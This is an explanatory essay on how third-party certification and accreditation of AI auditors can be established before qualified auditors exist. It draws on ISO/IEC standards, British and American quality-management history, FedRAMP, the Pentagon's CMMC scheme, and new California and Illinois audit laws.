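# How third-party AI certification can work before qualified auditors exist

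## What certification is, and why its first auditors are a problem

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California has given a state agency until the same month to act on selecting AI auditors (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). OpenAI has also endorsed mandatory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). However, there is no settled qualification for these auditors.

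Other industries handle this kind of checking through certification, a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or management system meets a standard. A factory can hold a certificate for its quality management, a manufacturer for a heart valve, a welder for welding. Each certificate is issued under a scheme, a set of rules that fixes what the auditor examines, against which requirements and by what method. The scheme owner, the organisation that writes and maintains those rules, can be a government authority, a trade association or even one of the bodies that issue the certificates.

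### First, second and third parties

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which publish a family of standards numbered from 17000 upward. The first, *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies checks by the checker's relationship to the thing being checked.

Tarn, a hypothetical frontier developer, wants to sell a hospital group access to its model. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and laws define them by computing power and revenue. When Tarn's own staff test the model, or an outside consultant does so under Tarn's control, that is a first-party check. When the hospital group sends its own engineers, that is a second-party check, because the group has an interest as a user. Checks by organisations that represent users are also second-party, and ISO/IEC's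 examples of such organisations include consumer groups and regulators. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of Tarn and has no interest in using the model.

The definition applies regardless of who pays the auditor. In most certification schemes the company under audit pays, and Illinois will allow this as long as the fee does not depend on the result. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm that Tarn does not control is therefore independent of Tarn, but it may not be impartial if it badly wants next year's contract.

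A third-party audit for a certificate follows a fixed order. Someone first has to state the requirements, because an audit compares evidence with them. The auditor then picks a sample of documents, sites or products and collects evidence about it. A reviewer considers whether that work was adequate, and someone decides whether it shows that Tarn meets the requirements. If it does, the certification body issues the certificate. The body then repeats parts of the audit at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if Tarn no longer meets the requirements. The certificate conveys assurance, but according to ISO/IEC it does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

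### Four documents that people call an audit

Tarn could bring the hospital a certificate for its management system, meaning the way the company organises its work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (17021-1, 2015) describes this certification as one way to provide assurance that an organisation has a system for managing the relevant part of its activities, in line with its own policy and the applicable standard. Tarn's applicable standard would be ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (42006, 2025) sets extra requirements for the bodies that certify against it. The hospital might learn from the certificate that Tarn assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them on a schedule. The certificate would not directly show whether the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and Tarn could follow its process correctly and still accept a risk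 that the hospital would refuse.

In product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), the certification body states that the product itself fulfils specified requirements. If those requirements included a limit on dosing errors, the hospital would learn roughly what it wanted to know. But some schemes keep testing samples from production and the open market, while others test only one specimen of the type. Under the second kind of scheme, Tarn could have its January model certified and be serving a different one by March. The standard also governs only the certification body and leaves the content of the scheme to the scheme owner, so a competent body can apply weak requirements flawlessly.

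Tarn might instead present a technical evaluation, in which outside specialists test the model, for example by checking whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes some outsiders who test a developer's safety conclusions with a different method, and others who add expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. Testers who only add capacity and work under Tarn's control would count as first-party in ISO/IEC's terms. An evaluation gives the hospital the most direct evidence of how the model behaves, but it covers only the behaviour the testers thought to try, on one version of the model, and often has no pass mark.

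It also gives evidence only about the past. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Someone can verify that the model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests last month, but they can at best validate the claim that it will be safe on the wards next year.

The remaining document, a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, comes from a certified public accountant, who examines a service provider's controls using criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The company describes its system, and its management asserts that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. The accountant then gives an opinion on both, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date.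 A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked in practice. Deloitte's *Providing assurance through SOC reports* notes that companies mostly use Type 1 only in their first year.

A SOC 2 report can be narrow in scope. The one held by the IT services company ANS (2025) covers a single named system and only the security criteria, not the AICPA's four other categories (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). The report is also a licensed accounting firm's opinion, not a certificate from a governing body. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* calls the idea of being "SOC 2 certified" the misunderstanding the firm hears most. From Tarn's report, the hospital could learn whether Tarn protects patient records properly, but almost nothing about the quality of the model's medical answers.

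The audit that Illinois will require is probably most like the accountant's report. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and signs a report. These duties do not include certifying that the model is safe.

### The chain of trust

Suppose the hospital receives the management-system certificate and wants a reason to believe it. It can trace the chain of oversight behind the certificate, starting with the auditor who visited Tarn.

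The auditor works for a certification body, the organisation that issues the certificate and is responsible for it. These bodies are mostly private. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certification bodies when they certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 governs them when they certify products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers how a body decides what its auditors must know, evaluates them, manages threats to its impartiality, and handles surveillance, appeals and complaints.

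Accreditation is a formal finding by an authoritative body, called an accreditation body, that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial for a named scope. ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), sets the requirements for accreditation bodies. They must be independent of certification bodies and their clients. They normally distribute no profits, and they regularly reassess the bodies they have accredited. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, whose *Certification Body Accreditation* tells users of accredited certification that they can be confident in the competence of the staff and the reliability of the results.

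Accreditation bodies, in turn, evaluate one another. Natalia Larrimer, writing for The Auditor Online, describes a rigorous on-site evaluation, after which an accreditation body is recognised for a specific capability, such as accrediting the firms that certify quality management. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, has run the worldwide arrangement since 1 January 2026. It replaced two older bodies, one for laboratories and one for certification. Regional groups still support the peer evaluations. The arrangement is meant to provide mutual recognition, so a certificate issued under accreditation in one country should be accepted in another.

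No higher body examines these peers. Their authority rests on recognition, often from a government. A note in the 2017 standard describes an accreditation body's authority as "generally derived from government", while the 2020 vocabulary also lists contracts, market acceptance (more or less reputation) and scheme owners. Governments can also designate auditors directly. EU member states do this with notified bodies, private bodies that assess products before sale. California plans to do it with what its law calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

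A certificate can be issued even when part of the chain behind it is missing. ISO recommends that certification bodies follow 17021-1 but leaves each of them to decide whether to seek accreditation, which is an outside check that they do. A hospital looking at an unaccredited certificate has only the certification body's word, which may be good, and no outside reason to believe it. If the accreditation body is not part of the mutual arrangement, the certificate may satisfy buyers at home but count for little abroad. If the accreditation covers quality management but not AI, the certificate's credibility rests on a finding about a different skill. The worst gap is vague requirements, because the certificate will then mean very little even if the rest of the chain is sound.

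### The circle

Each body in this chain vouches for the competence of the one below it, and the usual evidence of competence is a record of past audits. In a new subject nobody has such a record. A firm builds one by auditing, but careful clients want to see it before they hire the firm. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to shrink the pool of candidates significantly at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the institutional independence the law requires.

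The standard depends on the same experience, because its criteria improve when auditors find out which ones they cannot apply, which ones two colleagues read differently, and which ones every client passes. This process has barely begun for AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. *Going pro* (2025), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, found that AI assurance work was fragmented and largely ad hoc.

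California's law has this circularity built in. The state agency will designate organisations for their expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for assessing them, so candidates will bring some of those metrics and methods with them. Meanwhile, working groups will collect views on which standards to use. According to CalMatters, the designated organisations will submit annual reports, the first no sooner than 12 months after designation. This is a reasonable way to learn, but the state will choose its first auditors before it has seen a report from any of them.

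Accreditation bodies have the same problem one level up, because their assessors need to know what a good AI audit looks like to judge an AI auditor. They can learn this from a witnessed audit, a real audit at which they watch and judge the auditor rather than the client. But someone has to accept the unproven auditor before there is an audit to watch. ISO/IEC allow for a version of this problem by defining peer assessment so that "candidates" for a group can do the assessing as well as members. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, candidates are included because a new group has no members when it forms. Its founders are therefore admitted on the judgment of people who are not yet members.

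This problem is more practical than logical, because auditing takes several skills and people can demonstrate some of them in other fields. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with a background in cybersecurity audits, SOC 2 work or algorithm audits might acquire the missing knowledge by 2028. A scheme can also admit provisional assessors, who may audit for a limited time before the full qualification exists, or use grandfathering, which gives existing practitioners the new qualification without the new test.

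Each of these solutions assumes, without evidence, that experience of some other kind will carry over to AI auditing. The assumption is probably sound for checking records and interviewing staff. It is much less certain for judging whether a developer tested a dangerous capability well enough, because few people have that skill and there is no agreed answer to check their judgments against.

Buyers, for their part, cannot easily tell a good early certificate from a bad one, which leaves room for three failures:

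- Rubber-stamping is granting a pass without doing the work that would justify it.
- A certificate mill is a business that sells certificates with little or no real auditing.
- Scope gaming is drawing the scope (the sites, products, processes, risks and period that an audit covers) so that the certificate leaves out what matters while readers assume otherwise, as if Tarn certified its billing department and printed the mark on the model's sales page.

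## How the first accreditation bodies got their authority

A hospital that cannot judge Tarn's certificate for itself can ask which accreditation body approved the firm that issued it. This only helps if the accreditation body deserves its authority, and the first one in a field has no higher body to confirm that it does. Founders have dealt with this problem in four ways. Sometimes a government designates the accreditation body or the auditors themselves. Sometimes an existing accreditor takes on the new subject. Sometimes an industry body appoints itself without knowing whether others will accept it. Sometimes a government panel approves the first auditors and later hands the job to a private accreditor.

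Britain and the United States both had to invent accreditation for quality management in the 1980s, and they went about it differently.

### Britain: a council that advised a minister

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 5750, the first commercial standard for quality management systems, in 1979. *More Questions and Answers on the ISO 9000 Standard Series* (Breitenberg, 1993), a guide for the American standards agency NIST, traces it to a quality programme that the US defence department set up in 1959 and that NATO and the British defence ministry later adopted. ISO took over most of BS 5750 for its own ISO 9000 series in 1987. The drafters of that series mainly intended it for contracts between two parties and for companies' internal audits, according to NIST's earlier guide, *Questions and Answers on Quality, the ISO 9000 Standard Series* (Breitenberg, 1991). Selling third-party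 certificates went beyond that purpose, and Breitenberg warned that certifiers might interpret the standard inconsistently.

In May 1984 the British government signed a memorandum with BSI that set up the National Accreditation Council for Certification Bodies (NACCB) to check the certifiers. In Hansard's *electrical equipment standards* (1985), part of the official record of Parliament, a minister described how the system would work. The council would assess certification bodies against published criteria, and the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry would then decide whether to accredit them. Accreditation would be voluntary. The council was still developing the criteria, and the minister expected accreditation to begin in the summer of 1985.

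Accreditation began in March 1986, when Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance became the first accredited certifier. BS 5750 had existed for about seven years by then. That July, while several other certifiers were still being assessed, an MP asked the government to abolish the council. The minister replied that it was performing its functions well (Hansard, 1986).

The council therefore started with a memorandum, unfinished criteria and no record of judging certifiers. The minister had the final say but little to go on except the council's advice. According to Lab News' *Testing testing one two three*, the trade ministry had set up the council within BSI's structure, and BSI had its own certification business. The council was judging its host's competitors, and would have to judge its host too if BSI applied. Leaving the decision to a minister gave some protection against favouritism, but probably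 not much against honest mistakes.

By 1992 the certification industry had grown, and the MP Emma Nicholson asked the trade ministry whether the council had enough resources, whether the 1985 measures had made certification bodies more competent, and whether the council knew enough about information technology. The minister replied that the council only advised on whether certifiers were suitable, and that it recovered the full cost of its assessments through fees, so extra work would generally pay for itself (Hansard, 1992). This reply addresses money better than expertise, because fees can pay for more assessors only if people who understand the subject are available to hire.

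The council's most visible weakness was that nobody had to use it, so it had authority only over the certifiers that had asked for it. In 1994 another MP asked for guidelines on certifiers and consultants working in industrial sectors for which the council had not approved them. Michael Heseltine, who ran the ministry, answered in Hansard (1994) that certification and accreditation were commercial decisions for the parties concerned, although his department encouraged both. A few months earlier, Lord Ironside had asked what a medical practice's BS 5750 certificate was worth if it came from a non-accredited body. The health minister replied in Hansard (1993) that practices could decide for themselves how to demonstrate the quality of their service, and then described the assurance that accredited certification provides.

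### Adding new subjects to an existing accreditor

Once the council existed, the government could give it new fields to cover instead of founding a new body for each. The trade ministry developed TickIT, a scheme for software companies, and Breitenberg reports that the council was offering to accredit certifiers under it. In October 1993 the government chose the council to accredit certifiers of environmental management under a new British standard, BS 7750, and a European regulation.

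A consultation had shown clear support for that choice. But according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1993), the council had to start immediately to give it as much time as possible to develop arrangements with "the necessary environmental dimension". The government had appointed the council for its general skill in assessing certifiers and expected it to acquire environmental knowledge afterwards.

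There is a good case for this approach because an accreditor that has assessed quality certifiers already knows how to look for conflicts of interest, read a certifier's files, and tell whether it handles complaints properly. Most of these skills apply to any subject. The risk is that an accreditor can complete its usual procedure without noticing that it cannot judge the technical part. For example, a certifier of environmental management might have excellent records but auditors who know nothing about pollution, and an assessor who knows no more than they do could easily approve it.

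### The United States: a society that appointed itself

ISO published the ISO 9000 series in March 1987. People at the American Society for Quality Control (ASQC), a professional society, expected American companies to adopt the standards and to want accredited certification. Lofgren (2017) recalls in *Significant Events in the Pre-History of RAB* that ASQC saw itself as "uniquely qualified" to set up an accreditation system. In 1989 ASQC created the Registrar Accreditation Board (RAB). "Registrar" was the American word for a firm that certifies management systems.

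The society's claim had some substance. It managed American participation in the ISO committee that wrote the standards, and it ran their adoption as American national standards. This work made the society an authority on what the standards meant, but did not show that it could judge whether a certifier was competent, which takes different skills.

RAB owed its early business to product rules that the European Community was introducing. Under these rules, makers of medical devices, telecommunications equipment and some other goods could use an approved quality system as one way to show that they complied. According to Lofgren, a former president of RAB, manufacturers became interested in ISO 9000, registrars noticed their interest, and the need to oversee the registrars followed. RAB did not have to look for applicants because it was the only American body of its kind.

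RAB approved its first registrar in March 1991, four years after ISO published the standards. It had accredited 12 certification bodies before December 1991, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of its successor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. American companies had at first used registrars from Europe and Canada, but by November 1991 the number of American firms offering consulting, assessment or registration was growing rapidly, according to Breitenberg. There does not seem to have been a census of registrars when accreditation began. The nearest count is from February 1993, when "well over thirty" organisations based in the United States were selling registration.

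Those figures come from different dates, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of unaccredited registrars. Some American registrars held accreditation from a Dutch body, the only European one that worked outside its own country. Others relied on an accredited parent company abroad or on an agreement with a foreign registrar, and a few had none of these. Breitenberg writes that these differences caused "considerable confusion" among companies choosing a registrar.

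Meanwhile, companies kept buying certification. One directory listed more than 400 certified American sites in the summer of 1992, 80% more than in February, and its publisher counted 621 by late December. Breitenberg advised buyers to ask each registrar for references, its auditors' training and experience, and the industries its accreditation covered. This was sensible advice, but it left buyers to do much of the work that accreditation is meant to save them.

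RAB also needed someone to vouch for it. In December 1991 it agreed to run a joint national programme with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO. The 12 earlier accreditations moved into that programme. Independent councils came to govern the programme, while RAB ran its operations. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, said that people sometimes credited RAB with more influence than it had.

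RAB approved registrars for years before the US government endorsed its work. In 1992 NIST proposed a voluntary programme to assure foreign governments that American certifiers and accreditors were competent, but only for products that those governments regulated. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) still described government recognition programmes as in very early stages. NIST's programme eventually recognised RAB's successor.

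Measured from the publication of the standard, RAB's approach was faster than Britain's, and it met a demand that the government was not yet meeting. It was less prepared for a certifier to fail. When AT&T Quality Registrar decided to close, it was believed to be the first accredited registrar in the United States to do so, according to Quality Digest's *Quality Standards Update*. The company planned to keep operating until its last customer had moved to another registrar or its last certificate had expired. Even so, some accreditors were apparently unprepared for the news. About 70 registrars were operating in North America at the time, and experts expected more of them to disappear.

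### Governments that designate auditors directly

The European product rules that brought RAB its customers used another method. Where a rule required an outside check, each member state decided which bodies in its territory were competent to do it and sent their names to the Community's administration, which compiled the list of these "notified bodies". The states were responsible for ensuring that the bodies met a common set of European standards for laboratories, certifiers and registrars.

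Every member state then had to accept results from every other state's notified bodies, unless it had reason to believe that the testing was improper. This gave designation much more force than Britain's voluntary accreditation, because a manufacturer might be unable to sell a product without a notified body's approval. It also meant that each of the twelve governments depended on the judgment of the other eleven, because a state that designated a weak body put patients and consumers across the Community at risk.

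Bodies outside the Community could not join the list until there were agreements between governments. Breitenberg describes how American registrars could still take part as subcontractors. A notified body could give them part of an assessment if they met the European standards, but it remained responsible for the final decision. Newcomers could gain experience without anyone first certifying that they were ready to work alone. The notified body's responsibility was a safeguard only if it actually reviewed the subcontractor's work.

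### Handing the work to a private accreditor

Britain eventually moved its council, the NACCB, out of government. A statement in Hansard (1994) announced that a private company would take over the staff and functions of the NACCB and of NAMAS, its equivalent for laboratories, during 1995. Around 60 posts would leave the trade ministry. The company became UKAS, which does not distribute profits.

The handover was only partial. The new company would do the assessments and make recommendations, but the ministry would still grant accreditation, so accredited organisations could keep using marks that included the royal crown. The state still owns that symbol. Under current British policy, set out in *conformity assessment and accreditation*, the business department licenses it to UKAS, which can sub-license it to the bodies it accredits. Some of the private company's authority therefore visibly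 comes from the government.

FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, made a similar move much sooner after its start. It relies on private assessors to test cloud providers' security. A government board reviewed the first applications from assessors, and the programme announced the first approved firms in 2012. In 2013 FedRAMP handed the reviewing of applicants to A2LA, a private non-profit that already accredited laboratories.

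This sequence avoids part of the circle described earlier. The government can pick the first assessors on its own authority because it needs no accreditation to decide whom to trust with its own systems. By the time the private accreditor takes over, it has real assessments to examine. The weak point is that, until the handover, the officials who set the requirements also decide who meets them. This was tolerable in FedRAMP because the government was also the customer and would suffer from a bad choice. Officials who pick auditors for the public's benefit have less at stake.

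### How accreditors came to vouch for one another

A national accreditor solves the problem within its own country, but exporters need their certificates accepted abroad. Certifiers first tried to solve this themselves. In early 1990, eight of them, including BSI's certification business, formed a network called EQNET and agreed to promote recognition of one another's certificates. EQNET admitted only one not-for-profit certifier per country, so it could not serve the whole market.

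Accreditors followed in May 1991, when 13 European countries signed a memorandum of understanding that committed them to work towards an agreement that their accreditations were equivalent. At about the same time, RAB was negotiating mutual recognition with the Dutch accreditor that was approving registrars in RAB's own territory.

Two worldwide groups later did this on a larger scale: the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories. According to ANAB, their peer evaluation teams accompanied an accreditor's assessors on selected assessments to see how diligently the assessors worked, and peers re-evaluated each member at regular intervals. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both groups in January 2026.

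Peer evaluation is an improvement on self-appointment because people from outside the country now watch the accreditor at work. RAB had no such check when it approved its first registrar. But the evaluators work for bodies that also began by appointing themselves, and they can bring only the expertise those bodies have. They have more than thirty years of expertise in quality management, but they are all beginners in AI, and merging two worldwide groups into one does not give them more experience with it.

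### AI management systems: certificates before the rules for certifiers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 but did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the matching rules for its certifiers, until July 2025. During those 19 months, a company could seek certification even though the international rules for its certifier were unfinished.

Existing accreditors could extend their remit to AI, much as the NACCB had done for the environment, because the general standard for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to any subject. ANAB accredited an American audit firm, Schellman, for ISO/IEC 42001, and in January 2025 the frontier developer Anthropic announced that it held a certificate from Schellman.

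At least some certificates from this period were backed by an established accreditor that was itself subject to peer evaluation. An American company buying an ISO 9000 certificate in 1989 was in a much worse position, because RAB had not yet approved any certifiers. The first accredited certifier for BS 5750 took about seven years to appear and the first accredited by RAB took four, while accredited AI certificates took about one.

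Accreditors moved quickly because they already knew parts of the job. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not list what an auditor of AI management should know, so until July 2025 each accreditor had to decide this from drafts, its own rules or its own judgment. Two accreditors could reasonably have set different requirements for auditors, and a buyer would have seen the same standard number on both certificates.

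Accreditors also have to go back to the certifiers they approved before the new standard's AI-specific requirements were final, and check them against those requirements. Until they do, a certifier that has met ISO/IEC 42006 and one that has met only the general standard can both truthfully call themselves accredited. The hospital should therefore ask Tarn which standard its certifier is accredited under.

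### Three kinds of standing in American state law

US states are giving AI auditors official standing without relying on accreditation bodies. California passed two laws to do this in September 2026, and Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of licensing. The measures differ on whether someone must judge an auditor competent before it starts work.

California's SB 813 does test competence. An organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence, along with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply whatever documents the Government Operations Agency needs to verify the application. Besides the expertise in assessing risks that defines an IVO, the law, as CalMatters records it, tells the agency to consider at least three matters:

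- whether the applicant employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, including by refusing any fee that depends on the result
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses.

That is a test of substance, but the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Like the NACCB in early 1985, it has the power to judge applicants but no finished criteria for judging them. The law also does not require the agency to watch an applicant carry out an audit or to review a completed one, so an applicant could pass based on its staff's CVs and a well-written method. The agency may ask for more, and probably should, because a written application is poor evidence of how an auditor will behave when a developer withholds a document.

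The agency must consult widely as it writes the criteria, and its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the systems but work for the companies that IVOs will assess. Including competitors may stop one company from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but it is less likely to stop all of them from preferring criteria that are easy to meet.

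The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that calls the IVO's competence into question. It should plan for this before the first designation, since the closure of a single registrar surprised American accreditors.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given the designated bodies much more power. Under one version, according to CalMatters, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models as safe. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for injury or damage, but legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A later version, according to a California Assembly analysis, would have had a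 commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

Legislators dropped all of this and narrowed the definition of an audit. It had covered whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. It now covers the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case. California has therefore created a test of auditors' competence but gives developers little legal reason to choose an auditor that has passed it.

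By contrast, the other Californian law, AB 1405, binds every auditor in the market. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering with the same agency. But registration mostly involves submitting information. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor supplies its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It also supplies a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The auditor may redact trade secrets from that document.

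The law does not require the agency to decide whether the procedure is sound before issuing a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees an official number in an advertisement may well mistake it for an endorsement.

AB 1405 does require a registered auditor to ensure that the people on each audit collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. The agency can investigate when it receives a report of a violation, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency therefore checks competence after the fact, if someone complains. The people most likely to notice incompetence are the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects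 from retaliation, and the audited company, which has little reason to report an auditor that was too easy on it.

The law lets the agency make this stricter by adopting further professional standards, including standards of competence, that registered auditors would have to follow. The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For now, that condition removes most of the duty for much of AI safety.

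A licensed accountant or accounting firm must register, but the law treats it as meeting the requirements on independence, competence and report content if it follows its profession's rules. Its report must still cover the subject matter that the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

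This is close to grandfathering. The reasoning is sound for independence, because accountants have detailed rules on it and a board that can discipline them. It is weaker for technical competence in AI, which an accountancy licence does not demonstrate. The profession's code requires competence for each engagement, so a firm that took on an AI audit without the right people would be breaking that code. But a board of accountancy would judge the breach, and it would also need to find people with AI expertise.

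Virginia has not yet chosen between these models. Its study of licensing gives the state time to see whom California designates, and on what evidence, before it writes its own test. The study does not test or register auditors, so they cannot cite it as a qualification.

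## How the first auditors were qualified

An audit firm that a state has registered and an accreditor has approved still needs someone qualified to visit Tarn and decide whether Tarn's evidence is good enough. Schemes have six usual ways of qualifying the first auditors, and most combine several.

| Method | Who comes in | What they must pass | What they get | Usual fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
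| Grandfathering | People already doing the work | A check of their work history | The full qualification | Weak practitioners keep it for good |
| Borrowing from another profession | Accountants, security auditors and others with a related licence | The other profession's test, sometimes with a short conversion course | Permission to audit the new subject | They know how to audit but not what they are auditing |
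| Provisional assessors | Selected applicants with related experience | A short course or a selection panel | Permission to audit for a limited time | The full qualification arrives late |
| Course and examination | Anyone who meets the entry conditions | Usually a written paper | A certificate in the person's own name | The paper tests memory more than judgment |
| Witnessed audit | A trained auditor | A real audit in front of an assessor | Permission to work alone | Few people are competent to be the witness |
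| Pairing | An auditor and a technical expert | A separate check of each person's skills | A team that has both skills | The auditor cannot tell whether the expert is right |

Grandfathering is the fastest option because the people are already at work, but it is hard to reverse. A scheme that admits a hundred existing auditors without a test will probably rely on them to train and supervise newcomers, who then pick up their habits. Provisional status is easier to reverse because the permission expires. But if the full qualification isn't ready by then, the scheme has to either extend the permission or stop the audits.

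Courses and exams work well for qualifying large numbers of auditors, and the payment-card industry uses them to qualify its security assessors. A multiple-choice exam can test whether candidates know the requirements, but it can't easily test whether they would notice that Tarn had tested an older version of its model. A witnessed audit can test this, but a witness can watch only one audit at a time, and the first witnesses have to qualify some other way.

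Pairing an experienced auditor with a machine-learning researcher avoids the wait for people who have both skills. Suppose such a pair visits Tarn, and the researcher thinks Tarn's test for cyberattack skills was too easy, but Tarn's engineers disagree. The auditor has to write the finding but cannot tell who is right, and will probably side with the researcher. That works if the researcher is good, so the scheme has to test the researcher as carefully as the auditor.

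### The Pentagon's scheme for its contractors

The US defence department used most of these methods to qualify assessors of its suppliers' cybersecurity. Since 2016 it has required contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not applying them consistently. Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework, and in 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office.

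CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. At Level 2, those with defence-related information need an outside firm to check all 110 requirements every three years. At Level 3, which covers the most critical information, the department's own assessors do the checks. Level 2 therefore needed many private assessors at a time when none existed.

The Defense Department also needed someone to approve the auditors. The CMMC Accreditation Body, now called The Cyber AB, incorporated as a nonprofit in Maryland in 2020. It soon held webinars on the training future auditors would need, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported. The department signed a contract with it that November.

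The contract cost the department nothing, so the body needed other funding, and the obvious sources were the people and firms it would be approving. In September 2020 it advertised a partnership programme with a top tier priced at $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play, the body withdrew the programme, and its chairman left. The department was also meant to maintain the standard, but PubKGroup reported that a statement of work had put this in doubt. The scheme has since given the certification of individual assessors and instructors to a separate organisation. This removes one of the body's conflicts of interest, but the body still depends on the industry it oversees.

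The first class of provisional assessors had 73 members, and the department expected them to be ready by early September 2020. They had more influence than ordinary auditors, who apply a standard that other people have already argued over. They would help settle what the requirements meant in practice while conducting real assessments, with a company's contracts at stake.

The full qualification became available much later. Provisional assessors who wanted to keep assessing eventually had to pass the scheme's new examinations, as newcomers did. Federal rules now require a certified assessor to have at least three years' experience in cybersecurity and one in assessment or audit, and the requirements for team leaders are higher. Requiring provisional assessors to pass an examination is stricter than grandfathering them, because someone who did the work badly for two years can still fail.

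But while the first class waited, the department replaced the version of the scheme they had trained on. Contractors had complained about its complexity and cost, especially the cost of outside assessments, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version. It did not finalise the rule until October 2024.

From 2022, private firms could gain experience through voluntary assessments in which government assessors took part. This was a form of witnessed audit. Competent witnesses were available because the government assessors had already been checking contractors themselves, but few new fields have such a group.

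The same government assessors examine each prospective assessment firm, but GAO describes this as a check of the firm's own information systems. The check is useful because these firms handle sensitive client information. However, it gives a contractor little evidence that the firm's staff can assess other organizations' systems.

### Two thousand certificates for 100,000 companies

The number of assessors grew quickly. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. By 15 July 2026 there were 110 firms and over 1,000 assessors, according to The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The number of Level 2 certificates also rose. Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January* reports over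 800 early in 2026, including conditional ones, and The Cyber AB counted nearly 2,000 final certificates in July.

The department estimated that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment, while ExecutiveGov put the number at about 80,000. On either figure, only about 2% had a certificate. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon, which had around 100 third-party assessors, needed thousands.

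A certificate lasts three years, so 100,000 companies would need about 33,000 assessments a year, or 300 for each of the 110 firms. In the first half of 2026, the firms issued roughly 200 certificates a month in total. At that rate, the scheme could never have had more than about 7,000 valid certificates at once, because old ones would expire as fast as firms issued new ones. The firms may have been able to issue more, since most contractors did not yet have to hold a certificate and many were probably waiting to see whether they would. Even so, output would have had to rise about fourteenfold to cover all 100,000 companies.

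Most of the demand was due on 10 November 2026, when Phase II of the scheme would have required contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could win contracts involving this information. On 13 July the department, by then called the Department of War, suspended Phase II and ordered a 60-day review, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that "the math just simply doesn't math," according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). GAO had warned in March that the department had not assessed and documented how it would handle a shortage of private assessors.

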